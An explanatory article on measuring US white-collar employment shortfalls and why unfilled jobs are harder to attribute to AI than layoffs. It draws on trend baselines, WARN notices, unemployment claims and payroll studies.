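# Why missing job growth is harder to attribute to technology than layoffs

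## What does it mean to say that jobs are missing?

Missing job growth, which economists also call an employment shortfall, is the gap between the number of jobs that exist and the number that would have existed without some cause. It matters in debates about technology because an employer who buys labor-saving equipment can use it without dismissing anyone, either by leaving posts empty when people quit or retire or by taking on more business with the same staff. Fewer people then have jobs than otherwise would, but nobody can identify a particular worker who lost one. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, these debates have mostly been about artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the discussion has concerned office jobs in the United States.

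*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates the size of the American gap. The Burning Glass Institute studies the labor market. RAISE US is a $500 million effort to help states and employers prepare workers for AI, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched in June. The AI developer Anthropic and OpenAI's foundation help fund it, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026).

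Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs*, an article for the news site Axios, that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have about 33.4 million if employment had stayed on the path it followed from 2005 to 2019. The difference of 1.5 million is about 4.5% of the expected total.

White-collar employment has also fallen outright, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That fall makes up a little under half of the gap. There were roughly 32.6 million white-collar jobs in April 2023, and the 2005–19 trend now runs some 800,000 above that level. The remaining 800,000 jobs never existed, and they enter the total only because the trend is extended past 2019.

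The researchers wrote of the missing workers, "They're not being hired in the first place." They cautioned that AI may not fully explain the gap, and that higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share hardly changed across the broader economy. This contrast suggests AI may have played a part, but the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, and the share of postings doesn't measure the number of jobs.

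"White-collar" in these figures probably refers to industries rather than occupations. *A Productivity Regime Shift in the White-Collar Core*, by Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, groups together finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. The group accounts for about 20% of US employment, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). The November report very likely counts the same industries, since its 31.9 million jobs are also 20% of the country's 159 million. By that definition, a bank's security guard is a white-collar worker but a hospital's accountant is not.

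Other counts differ a little. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) gives a total of 34 million jobs because it uses the whole official "financial activities" sector, which includes real estate. It shows a similar fall since April 2023, of 2%, or again about 700,000 jobs. The two Axios articles, published four months apart, also differ on the date of the peak, with one putting it in November 2022 and the other in April 2023.

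People call these jobs missing because these industries used to add workers steadily outside recessions. In the decade to April 2023 they gained an average of 49,000 jobs a month, and since then they have lost 19,000 a month. Levanon points out that their output has kept climbing. Someone in 2019 who knew only how much these industries would produce in 2026 would have guessed a much larger workforce.

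### Hires, separations and the size of a workforce

A workforce can shrink without layoffs because of a simple piece of accounting. Employment at the end of a period equals employment at the start, plus the people who joined, minus the people who left:

E₁ = E₀ + H − S

Here E₀ and E₁ are employment at the start and the end, H is hires, and S is separations, which include quits, retirements, layoffs and all other departures. A layoff is a separation that the employer starts for reasons other than the worker's conduct. Economists call employment a stock, like the water in a bath, and hires and separations flows, like the water running in and draining out. The equation is an identity, meaning it holds by definition, whatever the reasons people are hired or leave.

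A firm of 1,000 people that loses 200 a year to quits and retirements must hire 200 a year to stay the same size. If it hires only 150, it ends the year with 950 people without laying anyone off, and after three such years it has 850. The Burning Glass Institute (2022) wrote in November, when workers were quitting at historically high rates, that a company could downsize rapidly just by leaving some of its openings unfilled.

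Suppose the same firm would ordinarily have grown by 2%, to 1,020. After the first year, it is 70 jobs short. Of these, 50 are a decline in headcount. The other 20 are growth that did not happen, and they do not appear in the firm's records. A neighboring firm that hires 200 people keeps its headcount at 1,000 and looks stable. If it would also have grown by 2%, it is 20 jobs short.

The number of missing jobs can also differ a good deal from the number of missing hires. When fewer employers are hiring, people have fewer places to go, and they tend to stay put. Suppose that only 160 people leave the first firm, because its rivals have stopped recruiting as well. With 150 hires it ends the year at 990, so it is 30 jobs short of 1,020, although it made 70 fewer hires than the 220 it would have needed to get there. Writing H* and S* for the hires and separations that would have occurred without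 the cause, the rule is:

shortfall = (H* − H) − (S* − S)

In the example, that is (220 − 150) − (200 − 160) = 30 jobs. A researcher who looked only at hiring would count 70, more than twice the firm's actual loss of jobs. For people trying to get hired there, though, 70 is closer to the loss they face.

The recent American labor market looks more like this second case than the first. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, used the phrase "low-hire, low-fire" for a market in which employers are uneasy enough about the outlook to put off hiring but not worried enough to make large layoffs. The national hiring rate is the number of people hired in a month as a share of total employment. It was 3.3% in December 2025, below its pre-pandemic level, according to a federal survey of job openings and turnover cited in the NYC Comptroller's *What Is Going on with NYC Jobs?*.

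A hiring rate of 3.3% on about 159 million jobs means roughly 5.2 million hires a month. In the first months of 2026, the economy added only 114,000 jobs a month, according to Axios, because separations also exceeded five million a month. If the hiring rate fell by a tenth of a percentage point and separations did not change, employers would make about 159,000 fewer hires a month, enough to turn the gain into a loss. Small changes in the hiring rate can therefore open a large gap in jobs within a few years while unemployment stays low. The unemployment rate was 4.3% when Axios published its figures in June.

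### The number that nobody can count

The figure of 1,020 was assumed for the made-up firm, but no such figure is available for real firms or economies. What would have happened without the cause under study is called the counterfactual, and no survey can collect it because it did not happen. Missing job growth is always the difference between the counterfactual number of jobs and the actual number, which statisticians can count.

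Analysts estimate the counterfactual with a baseline. In the November report, the baseline is the 2005–19 path carried forward to 2026. Someone studying the firm of 1,000 might use the firm's own past growth, or the growth of similar firms in the same year. For the same headcount at the firm, the shortfall would be 50 instead of 70 if similar firms had stayed flat, and 20 if they had shrunk to 970. The national figure also depends on the baseline. In Axios' February 2026 account, a baseline drawn from 2010–2019 hiring patterns gave a gap of 2.3 million.

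A baseline can also be wrong because of a confounder, another cause that changes along with the one under study and can be mistaken for it. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, and ChatGPT appeared that November, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). An analyst who compares hiring in 2021 with hiring in 2024 is therefore comparing a period of low interest rates before ChatGPT with a period of higher rates when chatbots were common. The analyst cannot tell from that comparison alone how much of the difference is due to either cause.

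Many researchers sort jobs by how much AI could affect them, using an AI exposure index. The index scores each occupation by how much of its work AI could do, or how much of it researchers observe AI doing. One common method starts with a list of an occupation's tasks. Raters judge whether an AI system could do each task or speed it up, and the score is the share of tasks that qualify. An office job with ten equally weighted tasks, six of which an AI system could do or speed up, would score 0.6, and a roofer's job might score close to zero. Other indices use records of what people ask AI systems to do.

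Exposure scores rank occupations. A high score does not establish that employers in that line of work have bought any AI, or that those who have will want fewer people, since a cheaper service may attract enough new customers to keep everyone busy. But if AI is holding back hiring, the effect should be larger where exposure is high than where it is low. According to Levanon, the office industries that have shed jobs also have the most exposed occupations. That fits the AI explanation, though it would be stronger evidence if these industries had nothing else in common.

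### How large is the gap, and what caused it?

News reports tend to run these two questions together. Irwin and Brown open with the 1.5 million missing jobs and immediately add that AI may be to blame. Their article goes on to give the researchers' cautions, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that AI is responsible for all 1.5 million. The researchers estimated how many jobs there would be if the employment pattern from 2005 to 2019 had continued. That estimate contains no information about AI, so it doesn't show how many of the missing jobs are due to AI. The old pattern could have broken for any number of reasons.

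The number of missing jobs depends on the counterfactual. The estimate of 1.5 million compares actual white-collar employment with what it would have been had it kept growing as it did before the pandemic. Measuring the effect of AI requires a comparison with a world that is otherwise the same, including the pandemic and interest rates, but in which nobody developed the new AI systems. That gap could be smaller than 1.5 million if other causes account for some of the missing jobs. It could also be larger if, without AI, the strong economic growth of these years would have pushed white-collar hiring above its old path. AI could even have held back hiring in an industry that is exactly on its old trend, where no gap appears.

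American manufacturing employment was 18% lower in 2006 than in 2000, a loss of 3 million jobs. That loss could be counted, but its causes were harder to establish. Axios attributes it to a mixture of the 2001 recession, deeper trade with China and advances in offshoring. With missing job growth, even the size of the gap has to be estimated, so an error in that estimate carries over into every later claim about how much of the gap AI explains.

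The firm of 1,000 might have hired 150 people instead of 220 because its loans had become more expensive, it had recruited too many people two years earlier, it had opened an office in another country, or it had bought an AI system that drafts its reports. In each case the identity gives 950 people and no layoffs, and the firm's payroll records would show the same. Only the managers' reasons differ, and the managers may not be sure of them.

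Analysts of the white-collar gap mostly argue over four causes. AI may do work that an employer would otherwise have hired someone to do, or the employer may hold off on hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon. Higher interest rates make it more expensive to borrow for expansion, and employers that are not expanding need fewer new people. Many companies overhired during the pandemic, in 2021 and 2022, and may have spent the following years reducing the surplus by not replacing people who left. Offshoring moves work to employees or contractors abroad, so the job exists but is not counted in American employment.

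## Why does a layoff leave evidence that an unfilled job does not?

Suppose the firm of 1,000 people had shrunk to 950 by laying off 50 of them. Its headcount at the end of the year would be the same as if it had left 50 posts empty, but an investigator would have much more evidence. The firm would have a record of each laid-off worker's name, occupation, wage and last day. Its managers would probably have given a reason in a letter or a press statement, and they might have had to notify the state government. Some of the 50 would then apply for unemployment benefits, which would create another dated record.

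### What the American records contain

The most formal record of a layoff is the notice that employers file under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. This 1988 federal law requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' warning of a plant closing or mass layoff. The notice lists the employer, the site, the number of jobs affected and the planned date. Layoffs of fewer than 50 people at one site generally fall outside the federal rule, so a firm that dismisses a few people each month may never file.

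In March 2025 New York became the first state to add an AI checkbox to its WARN form. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the box, according to *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026). By late May 2026 one company, the coffee maker Nespresso, had ticked it. Its notice covered 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in the state, or about 0.2%. Employers may see little to gain from ticking the box, so this figure is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate. California may also change its version of the WARN law. A state order gives the labor agency 180 days to recommend revisions to address displacement by AI, according to HRD America's *Is California a preview of what AI does*.

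Employers mention AI much more often in public. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help dismissed staff find new work, publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts by the reason employers give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the total at 75,321 for November and 692,510 for the first eleven months of 2026, which is 41% lower than a year earlier. Employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28%, to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. They have attributed 142,393 cuts to AI so far in 2026, about 21% of all announced cuts, and 214,218 since 2023.

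Announced job cuts attributed to AI have grown 160% in a year, while total announced cuts fell by two fifths. Part of that growth may come from a change in the reasons employers choose to give. AI first appeared as a reason in 2023, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), and companies can always choose a vaguer one. "Restructuring" was the leading reason in November 2025, with 20,217 cuts compared with 6,280 for AI, and a company that had reorganized around new software could have given either reason.

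The monthly figures also vary widely. AI was the stated reason for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, 40% of that month's total, according to CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges. In October it was the reason for about 1,300, or 3%. May and November together account for more than two fifths of the year's AI total, so a few large companies can probably change that total a lot.

All of these are announcements. CME Group advises caution because the count doesn't separate layoffs planned soon from those planned for later. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. A company with four years to do that can make many of the cuts by not replacing people who leave, and some of the cuts on the list would then be missing hires rather than layoffs. News reports sometimes treat announced cuts as completed ones. Inland News Today's *November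 layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), which reprints a story from The Hill, states that employers shed 75,321 jobs during the month, when they had only announced plans to do so.

New York's 0.2% is hard to reconcile with the national count. Even in the first eleven months of 2025, before the AI count rose sharply, employers nationwide blamed AI for nearly 5% of the cuts they announced. Some of the difference may come from which companies filed in New York. The rest suggests that employers cite AI more readily in an announcement than on an official form.

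The government's own surveys are broader but don't record employers' reasons. For the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), the source of the national hiring rate, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers each month how many openings they have, how many people they hired, how many quit and how many they laid off or discharged. The sample includes small employers, so the survey picks up layoffs that never reach a WARN notice. But the layoff figure includes dismissals for misconduct, and the results are broken down by industry rather than occupation. The bureau's better-known monthly jobs report doesn't record employers' reasons either, as Sellers (2026) points out in *The hidden AI jobs effect in the latest labor statistics*.

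Workers file unemployment insurance claims themselves. In California, those who lose a job through no fault of their own, and who earned enough beforehand, can receive up to $450 a week for up to 26 weeks. Claimants choose their former occupation from a list, and the state also records their age, education, region and last employer's industry. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched these occupations to AI exposure indices, so claims are the only one of these records that connects individual layoffs to the kind of work AI can do.

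Many people who lose their jobs never file for unemployment benefits, though. Some find work quickly or don't know about the benefits, and the self-employed don't qualify. Only about 55% of those who apply receive anything, according to Fortune. Young people often haven't worked long enough to be eligible, and graduates who have never been hired have no job loss to report.

### How a date helps

If researchers know when a layoff took place, they can compare the weeks before it with the weeks after. Hyman and colleagues at the California Policy Lab, a University of California research institute, did this for six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs. They took the planned layoff dates, which ran from March 2024 to April 2025, from the WARN notices and counted benefit claims by the employers' workers from ten weeks before each layoff to ten weeks after.

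Before the layoffs, the six employers together produced about 100 claims a week, which is what normal turnover would lead one to expect. In the week of the layoffs the number rose sharply, and it remained high in the weeks that followed. The researchers estimate that about 58% of the affected employees filed within ten weeks. The calculation subtracts the claims that would have come in anyway:

extra claims = claims after the layoff − (usual weekly claims × number of weeks)

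A firm that normally has 15 claims a week would expect 150 over ten weeks. If it dismisses 800 people and receives 615 claims, the layoff accounts for 465 of the claims, which means 58% of the dismissed workers filed. The usual weekly number is a fairly safe baseline because it covers the same employer only a few weeks earlier. The six layoffs also happened on different dates, so a bad month for the California economy could hardly have produced a jump in claims that lined up with all of them.

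The jump is good evidence that the layoffs caused the claims. It doesn't establish that AI caused the layoffs, because the researchers chose the employers based on company statements and press coverage. Claims would have risen just as sharply if the same companies had made the same layoffs after losing a large contract. People in highly exposed occupations filed a disproportionate number of the claims, which fits the companies' account, but the researchers drew the six employers from a list of technology layoffs, and technology companies employ many people in those occupations.

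Economists have used the same approach to follow workers over several years. The best-known example is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. It used administrative records from Pennsylvania to compare the earnings of long-serving workers who had left distressed firms with those of similar workers who had kept their jobs. The second group's earnings provided an estimate of what the displaced workers would have earned if they had stayed. The long-term loss averaged 25% of annual earnings.

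They also found that earnings began to fall before the workers left. A researcher who used the last year in the job as the "before" period would therefore have started from a figure that was already too low, and would have understated the loss. Starting several years earlier avoids this problem, but it is possible only because each worker has a departure date to count back from. The study measures how much a layoff costs a worker, so they didn't need to establish why the firm was in trouble.

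### The job that nobody filled

None of this is possible for the firm that hired 150 people when it would otherwise have hired 220. Nobody, including the firm, knows who the other 70 people are. Some took jobs elsewhere, some are still looking, and others may have gone back to college. A researcher cannot compare their earnings before and after, because not being hired didn't change what they were already doing.

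An unfilled job also has no date. Managers usually decide not to hire in small steps over many months, as people leave or departments ask for new posts, and sometimes nobody decides anything because nobody asks. Researchers who study hiring and AI therefore tend to use November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, as a substitute date. But that is not when any particular firm began to hire less because of it.

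Job advertisements don't record most of the missing jobs, because employers usually advertise a job only after deciding to fill it. JOLTS counts openings, and Indeed's data put US job postings 2.8% lower in July 2026 than a year before, according to The Irish Times (2026). But jobs that were never advertised can be detected only as a fall in the number of advertisements below some expected level, which again has to be estimated. Employers also post jobs that they have little intention of filling, and there's some evidence that generative AI has made this more common by making advertisements easier to write.

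Openings can still point toward a cause if they fall more at some firms than at others. Lichtenberg (2025), in *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists examined what companies told investors about the third quarter of 2025. The economists found that AI's part in layoffs was modest and unproven across the wider economy, but that companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings sharply. This could be because AI was holding back hiring more than it was causing dismissals, or because companies with weak prospects were the most eager to talk to investors about AI.

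The people who miss out on unfilled jobs do appear in other statistics, but those statistics don't link them to an employer. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. Any of the causes that analysts dispute could have produced that rise. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told The Irish Times that AI is enabling much of the decline in hiring, because existing staff can do a little more. If she is right, staff at thousands of firms have become slightly more productive and their managers have asked for slightly fewer people, without any firm buying a machine that replaced a worker.

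The layoff record is also much too small to explain the white-collar gap. Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 job cuts since 2023, about a seventh of the 1.5 million jobs that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate to be missing. The announced cuts probably explain less than a seventh of the gap, because some of them likely never took place, some were not really due to AI, and some were outside office industries. Smaller layoffs that were never announced would add something. But if AI is responsible for a large part of the gap, most of its effect must have come through hiring.

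### When the stated reason is wrong

Layoffs are easier to attribute to technology only to the extent that employers' explanations can be believed, and there's a good deal of evidence that many can't be. Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for cuts it made for other reasons. According to Lichtenberg (2026), the consultancy Oxford Economics concluded in January 2026 that firms "don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale", and suggested that some were using AI as cover for routine reductions. Companies have a motive to do this, since investors are less likely to welcome a company that hired too many people than one that is becoming more efficient.

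Narayanan and Kapoor describe three cases from 2026. In February the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, credited AI with making smaller teams possible. But Block's headcount had more than tripled during the pandemic, and the company was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist who turned down a large raise and quit wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI there. In April the social media company Snap laid off about 1,000 people and mainly cited AI. An activist investor had been pressing it to cut costs, and 150 of the jobs, in a range of roles, were in its augmented reality division, which isn't an obvious place for AI to have replaced workers. In May the press connected 3,000 cuts at the software company Intuit with its new deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, but Intuit's chief executive said that "none of it had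 to do with AI".

Surveys suggest that employers often emphasize AI when explaining staffing decisions. In one cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, 59% of US hiring managers admitted doing this when explaining hiring freezes or layoffs, because it is better received than citing financial trouble. Employers can therefore also misreport why a job went unfilled, if anyone asks them.

In another survey, of more than 1,000 executives around the world, 21% had made large headcount reductions in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made them because of AI they had put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a sign that executives have fallen for a misleading story, and they may well be right. But an employer who dismisses people because it expects AI to do their work would not have dismissed them if AI didn't exist, so by the definition used here, the dismissals are an effect of AI on employment, even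 if the software doesn't work and the company has to rehire. The definition excludes only cuts that would have happened anyway.

Attributing the layoff to AI therefore also depends on a counterfactual. If Block would have cut 3,000 jobs to save money without AI, then AI caused 1,000 of the 4,000 cuts, whatever Dorsey believed. Nobody outside the company can observe how many jobs it would have cut without AI, and people inside it may disagree about the number.

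A layoff also doesn't always mean a lost job, since the employer may hire someone else. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, when companies that sell AI, such as IBM or SAP, attribute layoffs to AI, they're mostly moving posts from older products to faster-growing ones. If a company lays off 500 people and recruits 500 others, it adds 500 to the layoff count and nothing to the shortfall. AI can also destroy the demand for people's work without taking over their tasks. Chegg, which sells homework help, laid off staff after students turned to chatbots, and an analyst who asked only whether software now did those employees' jobs would miss AI's role.

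Analysts therefore can't count the jobs lost to AI from layoff data, and the contrast with missing growth is less sharp than it first appears. But with layoffs, they still start from a known total. Block laid off 4,000 people, so AI can't have caused more layoffs there than that, and the argument is over what share to assign to it. Missing growth has no such limit, and there is no list of names to check an estimate against.

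### Layoffs among California's graduates

Researchers can use exposure indices to look for AI's effect on layoffs without relying on what employers say. Hyman and colleagues divided California's unemployment claimants into three groups by how exposed their former occupations were to AI, counting the top quarter of scores as high. Customer service representatives and software developers are in the high group, while truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the low group. If AI were causing layoffs on a large scale, claims from the high group should have risen relative to the others after 2022.

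Across California, unemployment claims from the three AI-exposure groups moved roughly in parallel through May 2026. The high-exposure group made up 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, and researchers found no statistically significant rise in its share. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) shows that high-exposure claims fell slightly in October 2026, to a three-month average of about 49,800.

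Among people with bachelor's degrees, the researchers did find that claims rose more in high-exposure occupations than in low-exposure ones. Monthly claims from the high-exposure group rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from high-exposure occupations also increased by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they were high in the information and professional services industries.

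The timing counts against AI as the main cause of the first surge. Claims peaked eight months after ChatGPT came out, which gave companies very little time to test the technology, reorganize around it and dismiss people. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of claimants' occupations to AI began to climb several months before the release. Hyman and colleagues think the 2023 rise probably reflects the aftermath of the pandemic, when technology companies were shedding staff they had hired during the remote-work boom. They find it harder to explain why claims stayed high into 2026 this way, but they don't attribute this to AI because they don't know which employers had adopted it.

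The study found no disproportionate rise in benefit claims by younger workers. Younger workers are less likely to claim benefits, however, so this is weak evidence that they have been unaffected.

### Fewer hires and fewer departures

Payroll records are better suited to studying young workers, because they include people who wouldn't qualify for benefits and record hiring as well as departures. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. To see how the gap opened, they calculated hiring and separation rates for each age group at each level of exposure.

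Separation rates have fallen since 2022 for both exposed and less exposed young workers, and they fell at least as much among the most exposed. If employers had been replacing young staff with AI, we would expect departures from exposed jobs to have risen, or at least to have fallen less. Hiring rates also fell for both groups, but after 2022 they fell further in exposed occupations. Because employment changes only through hires and separations, weaker hiring accounts for the whole employment gap between the groups in this sample.

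This can be consistent with the California study, where exposed graduates filed more claims, because separations include quits, which fall when there are few jobs to move to. For example, if 30 of 100 young analysts quit and 5 lose their jobs in a normal year, but 20 quit and 9 lose their jobs in a bad year, separations fall from 35 to 29 while layoffs nearly double. The extra layoffs would show up in the claims data but not in the separation rate. The studies also cover different people, since Hyman and colleagues looked at graduates of all ages in one state with an unusually large technology industry.

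Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that when fewer people quit, firms have fewer posts to fill, so hiring can fall even if firms want the same number of workers. That could explain a good part of the general decline in hiring since 2022. It doesn't easily explain the difference between exposed and less exposed occupations, because departures fell by similar amounts in both groups while the changes in hiring differed.

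A general slowdown in hiring could hurt exposed young workers more than others, even if AI had no part in it. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people who do them start work at 22 or later. A 23-year-old accountant is therefore more likely than a 23-year-old cook to be looking for a first job, and an economy-wide hiring freeze would reduce employment more among young accountants than among young cooks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at jobs that don't require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21, because in both groups the more and less exposed occupations depend on new hires to a more similar extent. They found that employment in the more and less exposed occupations still diverged in much the same way.

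## How far does the gap depend on the baseline, and how much is pandemic overhiring?

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that 1.5 million white-collar jobs are missing. They extended the 2005–19 trend for almost seven years, through a pandemic and a hiring boom, to an expected total that Irwin and Brown give as 33.4 million jobs. Even a small error in the trend's slope would throw off the expected total by more each year.

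### Fitting a line and extending it

The usual way to fit a trend is least squares, which picks the line whose squared distances from the yearly figures add up to the smallest total. For employment, analysts often fit the line to the logarithm of the number of jobs, because a straight line in logarithms means growth at a constant percentage rate. If the line stands at E₀ in the last year of the fit and the fitted growth rate is g, the baseline h years later is:

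baseline = E₀ × (1 + g)^h

Even the choice between a constant percentage and a constant number of added jobs changes the baseline. A sector with 30 million jobs in 2019 would reach 34.5 million by 2026 if it grew 2% a year, but 34.2 million if it added 600,000 jobs a year.

The fitted rate is an estimate, since employment wobbles around any line. For a year that lies d years from the middle of the fitted period, the typical error in the line's position is:

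error = s × √(1/n + d²/D)

Here s is how far the yearly figures usually lie from the line, n is the number of years, and D is the sum of the squared distances of those years from their midpoint. A fitted line pivots around its middle, so a small mistake in the slope barely matters there and matters a great deal far away. Suppose white-collar employment usually lay 1% off its trend. A line fitted to 2005–19 would then be uncertain by about 0.3% in 2012, 0.5% in 2020 and 0.9% in 2026. Shorter periods do worse:

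| Years in the fit | Typical error in the 2026 baseline | The same error in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–19 | 0.9% | 290,000 |
| 2010–19 | 1.3% | 440,000 |
| 2015–19 | 2.9% | 960,000 |

In a calm period such as 2015–19, employment probably deviated from its trend by less than 1% in a typical year, which narrows the difference between the rows. But all three errors are likely too small, because the formula treats each year's deviation as independent, and employment that is below its trend one year is usually below it the next. The formula also assumes that the old growth rate still applies, which the pre-2020 figures cannot test.

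A longer period gives a steadier baseline but may include events that an analyst would rather leave out. The years 2005–19 include both the collapse of 2008–09 and the recovery, while 2010–19 covers only the recovery, when employers were rehiring, so a baseline from that decade rises faster. This probably explains much of the difference between the 1.5 million missing jobs in the November report and the 2.3 million that Axios reported in February from 2010–19 hiring patterns. Spread over seven years, that difference of 800,000 jobs is only a third of a percentage point of growth a year.

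If the growth rate used to calculate the 33.4 million baseline is a quarter of a percentage point too high, the baseline is about 570,000 jobs too high and the gap shrinks to about 930,000. If the rate is a quarter-point too low, the gap grows to about 2.1 million. A rate that is two thirds of a point too high would account for the whole gap.

Changing the baseline affects only the estimated 800,000 jobs of missing growth, not the 700,000 jobs that white-collar industries have lost since April 2023. With the lower growth rate, for example, the estimate of missing growth falls to 230,000 jobs.

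A different baseline would give a much larger gap. By Levanon's figures, white-collar jobs grew by an average of 49,000 a month in the decade to April 2023. If growth had continued at that rate until October 2026, the industries would have added another 2.1 million jobs, and the gap would be about 2.8 million. That decade includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, however, so using it as the baseline means treating the boom as normal.

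### Hiring ahead of need

Overhiring, usually presented as a rival cause to AI, also distorts the baseline. Suppose a sector needs 1,000 workers in 2020 and 2% more each year, which makes 1,040 in 2022 and 1,104 in 2025. If its employers overhire in the boom and reach 1,104 by 2022, they have no reason to add anyone until 2025. An analyst who starts from the 2022 peak and assumes 2% growth would expect 1,172 workers by 2025 and report 68 missing jobs, even though the sector has exactly the staff it needs.

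If overhiring were the whole explanation, employment would stagnate or fall until it met its pre-pandemic path, then grow along it. Employment that dropped below the path and stayed there would count against that explanation, provided that the analyst has estimated the path correctly.

For white-collar jobs as a whole, the published totals allow a rough version of the test. A path that reaches 33.4 million in late 2026 would have been at about 32.3 million in April 2023 if it rises by 1% a year, or about 31.7 million if it rises by 1.5%. Actual employment was 32.6 million, so the industries had a surplus of between 300,000 and 900,000 workers. If employment then declined at a steady pace, it met the path between the end of 2023 and the summer of 2024. Employers who were only working off a surplus would have started adding jobs again by then, but employment ended up 1.5 million below the path.

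On this baseline, overhiring accounts for the first year or so of weakness but little of the present gap. It could account for more if employers reacted by cutting too deeply, in which case hiring should recover, or if the 2005–19 path overstated how many office workers employers needed even before the pandemic.

Employment shows some signs of recovery in professional and business services, which make up about seven in ten white-collar jobs. The sector employed 22.37 million people in December 2025 and 22.60 million in October 2026, a gain of 1% in ten months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Professional and Business Services (USPBS)* (2026). That is roughly the growth expected of a sector that has worked off its surplus workers, but this one appears to be starting from below its old growth path.

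The information industry, which includes software publishing, has not recovered. It had 2.86 million jobs in July 2025 and 2.78 million a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Information (USINFO)* (2026). Financial activities fit the overhiring hypothesis worst. Employment there reached its recent peak only in May 2025 and was 49,000 lower by January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported. A correction to the hiring of 2021 and 2022 should have begun well before that peak.

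### Industries full of programmers

Technology is where the case for overhiring is strongest. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, examined industries in which more than 10% of workers are "coders", meaning people in occupations that depend heavily on programming. The two Federal Reserve economists calculated average annual growth from the government's monthly survey of employers:

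| Industry | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | After ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private employment | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Information | 1.2% | 2.4% | −2.8% |
| Programmer-heavy industries | 3.8% | 4.7% | −1.0% |
| Computer systems design | 3.3% | 3.9% | −1.3% |
| Software | 8.8% | 10.4% | 0.1% |

Crane and Soto then plotted industries across the economy by their average growth in 2016–19 and their average growth from 2020 to July 2025, and fitted a line. Industries that had grown fast before the pandemic generally kept growing faster than the rest, but by a smaller margin, a pattern called mean reversion. The programmer-heavy group was exactly on the line. They conclude that its employment level is consistent with a "return to trend following Covid overhiring", but add that this will stop being true if growth stays sluggish.

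Their baseline is the experience of other industries, and comparing the group with its own past gives a very different result. Based on the growth rates in the table, employment in these industries was about 10% higher in July 2025 than in February 2020. Had it kept growing at 3.8% a year, the increase would have been about 22%, so employment was roughly 10% below that trend.

The boom also looks small compared with earlier growth. These industries grew less than a percentage point a year faster during the pandemic than before it, which left employment about 2.3% above the pre-pandemic trend after 32 months. Once employment began to shrink by 1% a year while the trend kept rising by 3.8%, that surplus would have disappeared in about six months. Overhiring can explain the gap after 2023 only if 3.8% growth could not have continued anyway.

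That is quite likely. An industry can't grow at more than twice the pace of the economy forever, and Crane and Soto's line is an estimate of how quickly such industries slow down. But they fitted it to growth through 2025, when AI may already have been holding back some of the fastest-growing industries. If it was, the line already includes part of AI's effect, and an industry on the line could still have fewer jobs than it would have had without AI. Industry totals can also hide changes in the mix of staff, and Crane and Soto find a shortfall of programmers within these industries.

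### Young workers after the pandemic boom

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether employment was returning to normal after the pandemic, using workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that appear in the ADP payroll records continuously from January 2018. They compared employment in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations with that in the least exposed fifth. By mid-2020, the most exposed fifth had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed, relative to 2018–19. It has since lost about 30 points against the least exposed, which erased the pandemic gain and left the gap between them about 17 points worse than before the pandemic.

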